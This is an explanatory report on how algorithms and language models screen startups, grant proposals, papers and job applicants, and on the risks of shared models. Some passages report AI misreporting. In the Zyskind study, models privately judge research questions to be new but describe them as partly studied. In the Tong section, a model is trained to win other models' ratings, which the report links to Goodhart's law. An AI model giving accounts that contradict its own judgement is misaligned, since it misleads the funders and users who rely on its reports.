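The later summary reports the advantage in big wins among startups that had survived their early funding rounds, and looking only at survivors can mislead. Suppose 40 of 100 distant startups survive and four become big wins, while 60 of 100 nearby startups survive and five do. Distant startups then have a higher rate of big wins among survivors (10% versus 8%) but a lower rate overall (4% versus 5%). The 2024 paper reports the advantage without this condition, which is some reassurance that the advantage is real.

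### Unusual founders with familiar ideas

Bonelli and Crumling seem to disagree about big wins because they made different comparisons. Bonelli looked at adopters' whole portfolios, while Crumling compared adopters' distant deals with their nearby ones and with other firms' distant deals.

Both could be right. Suppose a firm makes 20 investments, five of them distant, and each of the 20 has a 5% chance of a big win. After adopting the technology, it makes six distant investments with a 7% chance each and 14 nearby ones with a 3.5% chance each. Its distant investments have improved, but the average chance of a big win across all 20 has fallen from 5% to 4.6%.

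The two studies also measured different kinds of unusualness. A first-time founder in Nebraska who sells payroll software is unusual on Crumling's measures but typical on Bonelli's. A Stanford graduate in Palo Alto with an idea nobody has tried is typical on Crumling's measures but unusual on Bonelli's. A platform that tracks hiring and web traffic can find the payroll company because its data resemble those of earlier successes, even if none of the investment firm's partners has ever been to Nebraska. The platform has much less relevant data for judging the new idea, wherever the founder lives.

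A system can therefore back more people with unusual backgrounds but fewer unusual ideas. This fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it directly. A researcher could do so by applying Bonelli's text measure to Crumling's distant deals. *Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021), which compared matched portfolios, found that data-driven firms had more successful exits but more bias by location and gender. Exits can include modest sales, so the first result may not conflict with Bonelli's, but the second is hard to reconcile with Crumling's.

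Firms can choose how much of this risk to take. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at firms that use AI heavily. Most data-driven firms used scores with explicit cut-offs to decide which startups a person would look at. One interviewee estimated that only the top 5–7% of teams got a partner's direct attention. Some firms deliberately let through more weak startups to avoid filtering out atypical founders.

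People still made every final decision at these firms. But a rule that lets one partner champion a deal can't help a startup that no partner sees. The interviews can't show how often good startups go unseen, and the firms were early adopters that may not represent the industry.

### Mistakes investors make without an algorithm

Investors who rely on their own judgement also favour founders who resemble past successes, so a data-driven system might improve on their choices even if it selects narrowly.

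Diag Davenport, then a doctoral student at Chicago Booth, looked for investments that should have seemed bad at the time. He studied startups that had gone through one of the top 100 accelerators or incubators, programmes that help launch young companies, between 2009 and 2016 (Institutional Investor, *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments*). He trained his model on the years to 2013 and tested it on the rest, using a sample of 16,054 startups (LeCompte, *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*). Replacing the predictably bad investments with a stock-market index fund would have raised investors' cumulative return by 10%, before fees and costs.

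Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* estimates lost returns of $900 million on $9 billion of investments. It also reports a strong link between investors' decisions and founders' backgrounds, such as where they went to school.

This is good evidence that investors make avoidable mistakes in backing startups they should drop, but it can't show whether a model would find the winners they overlook.

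Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, could study both kinds of mistake because their data included companies with and without venture capital. They used a French government survey of 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010, linked to tax records. They trained a model on the first three cohorts, using more than a hundred facts about each founder and company at its creation, and tested it on the companies founded in 2010.

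The model's predictions largely matched investors' choices. The median company that received venture capital ranked at the 83rd percentile for its predicted chance of a successful exit. But investors also backed some companies that did predictably badly and passed over others that did predictably well. The table shows the estimated gain in the average return multiple (the money returned for each euro invested).

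| Portfolio | Increase in average return multiple |
|---|---|
| Investors' own choices, without the half that the model ranked lowest | 40% |
| The best predicted companies in the industries and places where investors already invest | 50% |
| Only the top 1% of all companies by predicted performance | Nearly 200% |

These gains are rough estimates, because a company without venture capital has no investor return to measure and Lyonnet and Stern had to impute one. Some of the companies predicted to do best may not have wanted an investor at all, or not on the terms offered. The gap narrowed but remained large when Lyonnet and Stern considered only the kinds of companies that usually seek venture capital.

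Investors gave some founder characteristics far more weight than the model's forecasts justified. Relative to the usual rate of backing, graduates of elite schools were three times more likely to get money than their prospects warranted, founders based in Paris were twice as likely, and men were 1.4 times as likely.

Lyonnet and Stern think investors mistake traits that are common among star founders for traits that make someone a star. Suppose one founder in 1,000 becomes a star, and 40% of stars attended an elite school, compared with 5% of other founders. An elite graduate is then about 13 times more likely than other founders to become a star. But her chance is only 0.8%, and an investor who thinks mainly of famous founders may act as if it were much higher.

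They also built an imitation model to predict which companies investors would back. Given one company with venture capital and one without, it identified the backed one 77% of the time, and 60% of the time when it used only the founder's gender, age and education. A firm that automated its screening this way would copy investors' habits, including the excessive weight they put on elite schools. The performance model avoided this because it was trained on all new companies, including those run by the kinds of founders investors ignore.

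### What precision and recall mean for rare successes

*VCBench* (2025) is a public test of whether language models can predict a founder's success from a career profile. It contains 9,000 anonymised profiles, and about 9% of the founders succeeded. Without anonymity, a model could recognise a famous founder and recall what happened next.

Precision is the share of a model's picks that succeed, and recall is the share of all successes that it picks. DeepSeek-V3, one of nine models in the original test, had a precision more than six times the base rate. GPT-4o had the best score on a measure that combines the two and gives precision more weight. Both models are now well behind the best available.

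High precision can go with very low recall. The table shows two invented models choosing from 9,000 founders, of whom 810 succeed.

| Model | Founders picked | Successes among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 22 | 55% | 2.7% |
| Broad | 430 | 130 | 30% | 16% |

The cautious model misses 788 of the 810 successes. Its precision would also be lower in the market as a whole, where success is rarer than in the test. *VCBench* puts the market's success rate at 1.9%. At that rate, if the model still wrongly picked the same small share of failures, only about 19% of its picks would succeed.

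The cautious model's low recall might not matter to a fund with money for 25 investments. Choosing at random from that model's list, the fund would expect about 14 successes, compared with eight from the broad model's list. If one of the 810 successful companies is worth more than all the others together, and is equally likely to be any of them, the fund has a 1.7% chance of backing it from the cautious list and only 0.9% from the broad one. The longer list is useful only if partners can pick well from it, or if the founders of the most valuable companies have less conventional careers than other successful founders.

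Career profiles can't show how a model treats unusual ideas, because degrees and previous jobs are weak evidence of whether anyone has tried a founder's business idea before.

### The streetlight effect

In an old joke, a drunk looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, not because he dropped them there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2024) examines when accurate data about some projects can similarly draw researchers toward those projects.

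In an illustrative example, five researchers search five candidate genes for the one behind a disease. One gene is worth 100, one is worth 50 and three are worth nothing. In each of two rounds, each researcher works on one gene and earns its value. Everyone sees all the results after the first round.

With no data, the researchers have no reason to prefer one gene to another. If each tries a different one, they earn 150 between them in the first round and are certain to find the best gene. In the second round they all work on that gene and earn 500, for a total of 650.

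Now suppose a database shows at the start which gene is worth 50. A researcher who tries one of the other four has a one in four chance of finding the best gene, so she expects to earn 25 in the first round instead of 50. The chance of earning an extra 50 in the second round is worth only 12.5 to her, which doesn't make up for the 25 she gives up. She and all the others therefore work on the known gene, and everyone ends up worse off even though the data were correct, with the group earning 500 instead of 650.

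The researchers have an incentive to free-ride. If one of them explored, she would lose 25 in the first round, but the group would gain an expected 62.5 in the second, four fifths of which would go to her colleagues. She would earn 87.5 on average if she explored alone, 100 if nobody explored, and 112.5 if a colleague explored and she copied the result. A director who could assign the genes would get the full 650 even with the database.

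Researchers search less when data reveal a project that is good but not the best. If the database had revealed a worthless gene instead, it would have helped, because the researchers would have had four candidates left and no safe alternative to exploring them.

Venture capital firms can also free-ride on each other's investments. Crumling found that after a data-driven firm made its first investment in a region with little venture capital, later activity there rose by roughly 10–30%, apparently because other investors learned from that investment. But the first firm owns shares in the startup it backed, so it keeps more of the gain than a scientist whose rivals can read her results.

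Hoelzemann and colleagues tested their theory in an online laboratory experiment in which groups searched among projects of unknown value. Revealing the true value of one project could lower individual earnings by 12% and the group's chance of finding the best project by 54%. Because the researchers controlled what participants knew, the experiment is good evidence that accurate data can narrow a search. Scientists have more reason to explore than the participants did, though, because their careers last longer than an experiment and they can win fame by being first.

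In real genetic research, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that diseases with a promising early genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs. This fits the theory, but early targets were not randomly assigned to diseases. A disease's biology may affect both where the first promising gene appears and how much is left to discover.

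## Can language models recognise promising work that is unusual?

The investors' platforms scored startups mostly on recorded facts, such as a founder's career or a company's web traffic. A language model can read the proposal itself. If a scientist's CV mentioned four years in a classified laboratory, the model could use what it learned in training about such laboratories, even if no past applicant had worked in one. Whether this helps unusual cases depends largely on what developers trained the model to predict.

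### Three ways to get a score

Suppose an ecologist proposes to treat epilepsy with a compound from a soil fungus, and nothing in the funder's files resembles the idea. The funder could use a general-purpose language model to score it. Because the model was trained on a wide range of text about both fungi and epilepsy, it may identify a connection that a specialist reviewer would miss. But it has no fixed outcome to predict, and it may produce the sort of score that reviewers usually give.

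A model tuned to imitate a funder's past reviews will score a proposal low if the text resembles work that the reviewers disliked.

A developer could instead train the model on later results, usually citations. The model would then learn only from work that somebody carried out and published. If nobody has tried anything similar, it would have to extrapolate from work that resembles the proposal in other ways.

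### How la Caixa screens proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, gives biomedical grants of up to €1 million in Spain and Portugal. It uses an imitation model to remove weak proposals before peer review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works.

The foundation trained three small language models on the full text of past proposals and their review scores, leaving out applicants' names and institutions. For the 2023 round, the bottom class consisted of past proposals whose average score was below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8. If all three models place a new proposal in that class, two experts look at it briefly, and either can send it to full review.

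The labels are based on average scores, so they don't record disagreement among reviewers. A proposal with scores of 8, 5 and 3 averages 5.33, which puts it in the bottom class, so the models learn to treat it as one of the worst. A proposal with scores of 6, 6 and 5 averages 5.67, which is enough to keep it out of that class.

For 2025, Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which reproduces extracts from a Nature report, gives the number of proposals flagged and reinstated. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* confirms the number removed.

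| | 2022 (trial only) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Reinstated by the experts | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Removed | 86 (on paper) | 63 | 76 |
| Removed proposals that deserved funding | 1, by the foundation's own later decision | Unknown | Unknown |

In 2025 the foundation sent the other 638 proposals to peer review and funded 34. At least three experts review each proposal, so removing 76 proposals avoided at least 228 full reviews but required 244 quick checks.

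The 2022 figures are the most informative because the foundation ran the models alongside its normal process without acting on the results. Apparently only one of the 116 proposals the models flagged reached an interview, compared with about 15% of all proposals. The models are good at finding proposals that this funder's reviewers will reject.

The exception was an outlier that the models had flagged and the two experts had agreed to discard. The foundation later funded it, although its description was very different from those that usually succeed and some reviewers thought its impact would be too local. The experts also voted to discard a second unusual project, which the models had not flagged and the foundation later funded. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. But Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that, at a workshop after the trial, the experts learned that the models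 can flag a proposal for being "too special or innovative", and that recognising the value of such a proposal was the experts' job.

The human check may be weak on promising but unusual proposals. The foundation chose experts who had sat on its past committees and knew what it usually funds, so they probably share the habits that the models learned. None of the 30 proposals they reinstated in 2022 reached an interview. Of the 35 they reinstated in 2023, one reached an interview, but it was not funded.

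### Why the removed proposals reveal nothing

Since 2023 the foundation has acted on the flags. Removed proposals get no review scores, interview or grant, so selective labels now hide any mistakes. A foundation staff member told Nature that the removed proposals "have no chance of being finally selected". The 2022 trial shows that this is nearly, but not always, true. Nobody can check the claim for later rounds unless the applicants find money elsewhere.

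Retraining could make this worse. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that, as the system develops, proposals removed at this stage would count as examples of the bottom class even though nobody has scored them. If the models and experts wrongly rejected the soil-fungus proposal, the next version of the models would learn from that rejection as if reviewers had confirmed it.

Even the 2022 trial measured errors against the foundation's own choices, and those are uncertain. In 2020, the average shortlisted proposal moved 3.79 places, out of 12, between the ranking by review scores and the ranking after interviews. Two unrelated rankings of 12 proposals would differ by an average of 3.97 places. Range restriction explains some of this, since only proposals with high scores reached the interviews. Still, the scores used to train the models were almost no help in predicting which shortlisted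 proposal was best. Models trained on such scores can help filter out the weakest proposals, but can't be relied on to find the most promising ones.

### General models as grant reviewers

Most evidence on general models and grants comes from small, fairly old models. Grant applications are confidential, so researchers have used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a secure computer.

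The largest study, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), tested six such models, all from 2025, on 2,267 applications made to two UK research councils in 2023. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each application ten times with differently worded instructions. The table shows how its average score correlated with the experts' scores.

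| Comparison | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma with the experts' average score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma with one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other, even though it saw only two sections of each application. Panel members agreed with each other much more, but they had read the same reviews before scoring, which probably increased their agreement.

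These correlations are low partly because reviewers' scores are noisy. Suppose each reviewer's score is a shared expert opinion plus an independent error. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, each would then correlate with the shared opinion at √0.24, or 0.49. Under the same assumption, Gemma's scores would correlate with it at about 0.38.

If scores are normally distributed, a model this accurate could remove its bottom tenth of applications and lose only about 1.4% of those in the experts' true top 5%. But its own top 5% would include only 18% of them. A weak model can therefore be useful for triage and still be poor at identifying the best work. The 1.4% is an average over all applications, and if the model makes its worst errors on unusual ones, most of the top applications it removes will be unusual too.

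*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar test on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' when it was given only titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues report a correlation of 0.24 when it was given the full text. The sample is too small to show that the difference is real, but the model evidently needed little detail to reach this level of agreement with reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models judging published papers may recognise topics and methods that reviewers in a field tend to like. A model that works this way would have little basis for judging a new topic or method.

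The Swedish data also show why a model's agreement with human scores is a poor test of whether it recognises merit. An earlier analysis of the same competition found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores, so a model that matched those scores perfectly would reproduce this bias.

### Do models notice papers that reviewers missed?

Published papers offer a better test, because later citations provide a measure of success that doesn't depend on the original reviewers. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on papers from a dataset of about 28,000 with public reviews. The models' scores were far too high, especially for papers that people had rated worst, and barely correlated with reviewers' scores. Stricter instructions and more reasoning greatly reduced the errors in a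 follow-up test, so part of the inflation came from how the researchers had prompted the models.

The table compares human scores with those of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

| Outcome | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Disruption (later papers cite the work but not its sources) | −0.09 | −0.21 |

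The model predicted citations better than reviewers did, but it tended to mark down disruptive work more than they did. If this held more widely, replacing reviewers with such a model would raise the average citation count but put disruptive papers, one kind of unusual work, at a greater disadvantage.

The results for novelty are hard to interpret because the direction of the scale is unclear. The measure is a z-score, on which low values mean unusual combinations. Scores from most of the models had a weak positive correlation with it, and human scores had a weak negative one. Unless Akella and colleagues reversed the scale, most of the models tended to score familiar combinations higher, while reviewers tended to score unusual ones higher. The results for conventionality follow the same pattern, as we would expect if neither scale was reversed.

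Akella and colleagues also tested whether scores could identify "hits", meaning papers in the top 1% for citations. The test set included hits that reviewers had rated highly, hits they had missed, and ordinary papers they had overrated. Given one hit and one other paper, gpt-oss-120b would score the hit higher 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the reviewers and 53% for another model, Qwen3-Next.

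This is weak evidence that models can find what reviewers miss. The set was chosen partly to include papers that reviewers had misjudged, which puts the reviewers at a disadvantage. In the follow-up test, only 339 of the set's papers were usable for gpt-oss-120b, so the gap between 60% and 57% could easily be chance. The comparison also covers the whole set, so it doesn't show how many of the reviewers' missed hits the model would have identified.

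The model's training data may also have included information about how some of the papers turned out. A paper with five years of citations came out in 2020 or earlier, and the training data for a 2025 model probably includes later papers that build on the most famous ones. Reviewers had to judge the work before those later papers existed.

Newer papers avoid this problem but have no long-term results. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 600 papers from recent machine-learning conferences with reviews by five AI systems, three of them tuned on reviews. Some systems caught more serious flaws than people did, but only the human reviews' scores differed between accepted and rejected papers, largely because the conferences used those reviews to decide what to accept. Some systems' advantage in finding flaws is more informative, though it may not help brilliant but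 uneven proposals, which already tend to lose when reviewers list their weaknesses.

### What does a citation label reward?

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which of two papers got more citations. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date. A pair counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

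| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (2025), before training | 69.7% |
| The same model, after training | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026), with no special training | 81.6% |

The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, scoring 83.1%. It also kept its advantage over the untrained version when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic or papers on closely related topics, so it learned more than which universities and subjects are popular.

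The model still learned what usually wins, because the label doesn't record the size of the win. Suppose idea A has a 10% chance of 5,000 citations and otherwise gets 5, while idea B always gets 30. Tong and colleagues define impact as expected total citations, so by their definition A is much better, with about 505 to B's 30. But B wins 90% of the pairs. A model rewarded for picking winners should always choose B, and it would never learn that A sometimes gets more than a hundred times as many citations.

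The labels for the 2025 papers also rest on at most a year or two of citations, and highly novel papers usually gather citations slowly at first. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that early citations can miss work with a delayed impact, and they leave recognising "distinctive and diverse research ideas" to future work.

The citation-trained model also picked the paper with better review scores in 88.5% of pairs submitted to a machine-learning conference, although it had not trained on reviews. It seems to have learned qualities that reviewers and citing authors both like. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a substitute for reviewers, but it is a bad sign for using citation labels to find what reviewers overlook.

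Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train another model to propose research ideas. Other language models chose the new ideas over those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody has carried out the proposed research, so the result shows only that a model can be trained to produce ideas that other models rate highly. Goodhart's law is most likely to be a problem in this setting.

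### A gold standard made from citations

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from around 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max, on 300 papers in six fields. The models' scores for disruptiveness, semantic novelty and conceptual innovation had near-zero correlations with the benchmark's own scores.

A correlation near zero could mean that even recent models can't recognise unusual work, that the formulas used as the correct answers don't measure novelty, or both. The formulas score novelty with measures such as how far a paper's text is from its neighbours and how many topics it spans, and no expert checked whether these scores match real originality.

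The overall score is also a strange target for anyone looking for outliers. Citations and journal prestige make up about 45% of it, and the number of authors and countries makes up another 10%. The three measures of originality together make up 33%. A paper that scored 80 on those three and 40 on everything else would get 53 overall, while one with those scores reversed would get 67, so a model that learned this standard would rank the less original paper higher.

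Most of the models did better when they could look up bibliographic data. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, rose from 28 to 52 out of 100 on one of the benchmark's two scoring schemes. But the data included each paper's citation count and journal, which are part of the answer. Without the data, every model got one of the two lowest grades. Those results are a better guide for funders, because a new proposal has no citation count or journal.

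### Familiar writing and new questions

Language models may also favour familiar text because people do. Developers refine a model by asking people to choose between pairs of answers, then training it to produce the kind they choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in these choices. People tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their choices makes a model's answers less varied. A 2025 paper on a method called verbalized sampling helped to identify this bias. The method tries to restore variety by asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picking among them at random.

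This finding is about what models write and may not apply to how they judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed models through training and found that the later stages made their writing more predictable but barely changed how strongly they preferred predictable writing when judging. That preference may have other origins. The paper cites earlier work showing that models acting as judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

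Predictable writing can also describe an original idea. The ecologist could explain her fungus in ordinary prose, and a model that rates such prose highly might score her well. None of these findings shows how a model would treat an unusual idea in a familiar style, or how much it would mark down a good idea for being oddly written.

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence on whether models can tell that an idea is new. It concluded that models had a limited understanding of novelty. The study tested general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, as well as models tuned on reviews, which often failed to follow instructions. But each model saw only the authors' own description of what was new, and one of the main tests was whether its mix of praise and criticism matched the reviewers', which measures imitation more than knowledge of the field.

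The newest results are better and suggest a different problem. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, Astra correctly identified 98% of the questions as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time. It tended to overstate what related papers had shown, which made the questions sound partly studied.

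The gap between judgement and report appeared in all six leading systems. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones had more accurate judgements but larger gaps. A well-written summary by a highly capable model could therefore give a funder the wrong impression. On the scale used for the Swedish fellowships, a question already studied scored 1 out of 4 and a clear and original one scored 4, so the wording of a summary could decide an application.

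This seems fixable, since Astra reported the question's status clearly 95% of the time when Zyskind built each answer from the model's direct judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited. Before asking a current model for an overall opinion, a funder should probably ask it whether anyone has done the work, and check the papers it cites.

Recognising that a question is new is still much easier than recognising that it is promising. Many questions are unstudied because they are dull or impossible to answer. Zyskind's questions came from accepted papers, so reviewers had already removed most of the dull or unanswerable ones.

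### What UKRI's trial can find out

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in the UK, announced in September 2026 that it would explore AI-assisted assessment. It is starting with a retrospective trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the panels' decisions. UKRI has not published any results.

UKRI has also funded a university project that tests AI as a filter for weak proposals, an extra reviewer, a summariser of other reviews and a set of specialist scorers. According to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, the project will measure the consistency of decisions, the time they take and reviewers' workload. These measures don't include what the research achieved.

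Comparing an AI system's choices with past decisions can show whether AI would save time without changing many outcomes, but not whether AI or the panels are better at finding exceptional work. It could easily make the worse one look better. Suppose 1,000 past applications included 10 that would have led to exceptional results, and the panels funded four of those 10. An AI system choosing the same number of projects overall would have funded five of the 10, including two that the panels also chose.

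| | Panels funded | Panels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI would have funded | 2 exceptional projects, results known | 3 exceptional projects, no results |
| AI would have rejected | 2 exceptional projects, results known | 3 exceptional projects, no results |

The AI system does slightly better, picking five successes to the panels' four. But UKRI can see only the four successes it funded, and the system would have rejected two of them. The system would therefore appear to lose half of the best work, and UKRI would not count the three successes that the panels missed. Some rejected applicants will have found other funding, and their results would fill in part of the last column, but probably not for the strangest proposals.

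UKRI could learn more by following the funded projects that the AI system would have rejected. If several turned out to be exceptional, that would be good evidence against using the system. But this test is hard to run fairly with a current model. The results of applications from 2010 are well known and may be in the model's training data. Using applications from 2025 would largely avoid this problem, but nobody will know for years which of them led to something exceptional.

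## What happens when employers share a model and applicants share a writing tool?

One selector's mistake about an unusual candidate matters less if another selector might accept her. Suppose ten employers each have an 80% chance of rejecting an able candidate with a strange CV. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they all use the same model and the same cut-off, they all make the same decision, so the chance that all ten reject her is 80%.

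Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many selectors rely on the same or similar models. Applicants increasingly use the same tools too, because many now write their applications with a language model.

### Ten applications, one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers screened applicants with models from pymetrics, a company that uses up to 16 short computer games to measure applicants' traits, such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random profiles in the pymetrics database.

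These models come close to imitating an employer's current staff, because the label records whom the employer already employs. A candidate who would be excellent but plays the games differently from everyone there could easily score low. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of the applicants for a position. Employers probably rejected most of those applicants without anyone reading their applications, since a typical position drew about 2,400 applicants.

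Most employers had their own models, and only 42 models served more than one company. But the models all used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. One poor performance on the games could therefore hurt an applicant's chances with several employers during that time.

Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Among the 522 who applied to ten, 4% got none, or about 21 people. If every position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The real figures were also higher than a more careful baseline that Bommasani and colleagues calculated from each position's own rejection rate.

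Separate employers would also tend to reject the same weak applicants, so this doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections. Suppose one applicant in ten is weak enough for each employer to reject them 90% of the time, while the others face a 37% chance. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but now about 8% of people who send four applications are rejected every time, as are 3.5% of those who send ten, even though every employer decides independently.

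Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the firms' rejections looked independent of one another. But the researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak ones for the firms to agree on rejecting. The pymetrics data include no measure of applicants' quality, so nobody can say whether any of those 21 people would have excelled.

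When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, which is reassuring. But an applicant with only 52 would still have about a one in three chance of being rejected for all ten of ten positions chosen at random. In a simulation where people applied only to positions connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent. 84% of the real applicants applied for only one position.

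The study also shows that an audit can miss a problem if it averages across positions. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a gap too small to fail the usual US test for discrimination. But at 10.6% of individual positions, the gap for Black applicants was large enough to fail it. For the same reason, an audit of how models treat unusual candidates would need to check each position separately.

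### Does a shared model leave more people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken, because sharing a model doesn't change the number of jobs. If every employer uses the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on down the list.

The opening example ignores the limited number of jobs. Suppose there are 100 applicants and ten employers with two jobs each. If each employer independently made offers to 20% of applicants, about 89 people would get at least one offer, but there are only 20 jobs. For only about 20 people to get an offer, each employer could select just 2.2% of applicants, because 1 − 0.978¹⁰ is about 0.2. An unusual candidate would still have ten separate chances, but each would be much smaller than in the opening example.

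A shared model therefore mainly changes who misses out. Having ten different models helps our candidate if her low score is a quirk of one of them, but not if they would all score her too low because they learned from similar past cases.

Hedden and Raghavan assume that algorithms make the whole hiring decision. They argue that getting past a filter to a human reader is usually worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job. This is less convincing for unusual candidates, because a reader might understand something the model has no data on, such as four years in a classified laboratory. The number of files people read also isn't fixed, unlike the number of jobs. A shared first filter can reduce the number of candidates who ever reach a reader, which is one reason some critics of monoculture would randomise part of the screening.

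### When each employer's best choice is worse for all

A shared model can also lower the quality of the people hired, even if it is more accurate than the models it replaces. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 paper in which Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg proved this for two employers who hire one person each, in random order.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each employer has a private model that ranks them correctly 60% of the time and at random otherwise. Employers can instead use a shared model that ranks them correctly 63.5% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person an employer hires.

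| This employer uses | Other employer uses its private model | Other employer uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Its private model | 6.60 | 6.55 |
| The shared model | 6.74 | 6.59 |

An employer gains by using the shared model whatever the other employer does. But if both use it, each gets 6.59 instead of 6.60. When the shared ranking is wrong, it is wrong for both employers, whereas a second private model might identify a good candidate whom the first one missed. The loss here is tiny, and Hedden and Raghavan also call the gap in the original paper modest.

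Peng and Garg (2024) found a much larger gap in a model with many employers, each of which sees a candidate's true quality plus an independent error. A candidate gets an offer if her highest score from any employer clears the cut-off, so each employer in effect holds a golden ticket. As the number of employers grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100% if large errors are rare enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, hiring becomes random instead, because the highest score then mostly reflects one very large error.

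Hedden and Raghavan have three replies. Employers' errors are not really independent, because people share prejudices and models share training data. Employers who can choose their own models will look for information that their rivals lack, which limits the damage. A shared model could also pool what every employer knows. In their simulations, a model that averaged all the employers' estimates picked slightly better candidates than separate models did, and both picked better candidates than an ordinary shared model.

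Pooling works well in those simulations because every employer's estimate is equally informative. If only one of ten employers knows what the classified laboratory does, a simple average gives that employer's estimate a tenth of the weight. The simulations also measure the average quality of the people hired, so they are weak evidence about exceptional success. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is practical, since someone would have to collect all the opinions.

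### Who finds out that the model was wrong?

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a shared model explores too little. In the earlier example, graduates of an unfamiliar training course are better than an employer's usual applicants, but an employer that interviews only five graduates has a one in three chance of wrongly giving up on the course.

If ten employers each interview a different five graduates of the course, about three of the employers will give up on it, but the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 50,000. If all ten rely on a model trained on one employer's five interviews, the chance that they all give up is one in three. A model trained on all 50 interviews would wrongly rate the course below the usual applicants about 5% of the time, but every employer would then make the same mistake.

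Hedden and Raghavan found the same pattern when they simulated employers hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Employers who started with different information made better hires overall than those who started with the same information, and pooling all the information produced the best hires. The simulation assumes that every employer learns how everyone else's hires performed. Real employers rarely publish that information, so they would correct a shared mistake more slowly.

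### Different models, similar mistakes

Applicants may not regain many second chances if employers use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too.

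Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. If 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants and chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none. Some of those résumés were presumably poor matches for any of the jobs.

Accuracy can still matter more than variety. In a simulated job market, the applicants people had rated highest were most likely to get jobs when employers used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. Among the markets that used language models, these applicants did worst when every employer used the same randomly chosen model. The study only covers models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't confirm whether current models are more alike, though the link between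 accuracy and agreement suggests they could be.

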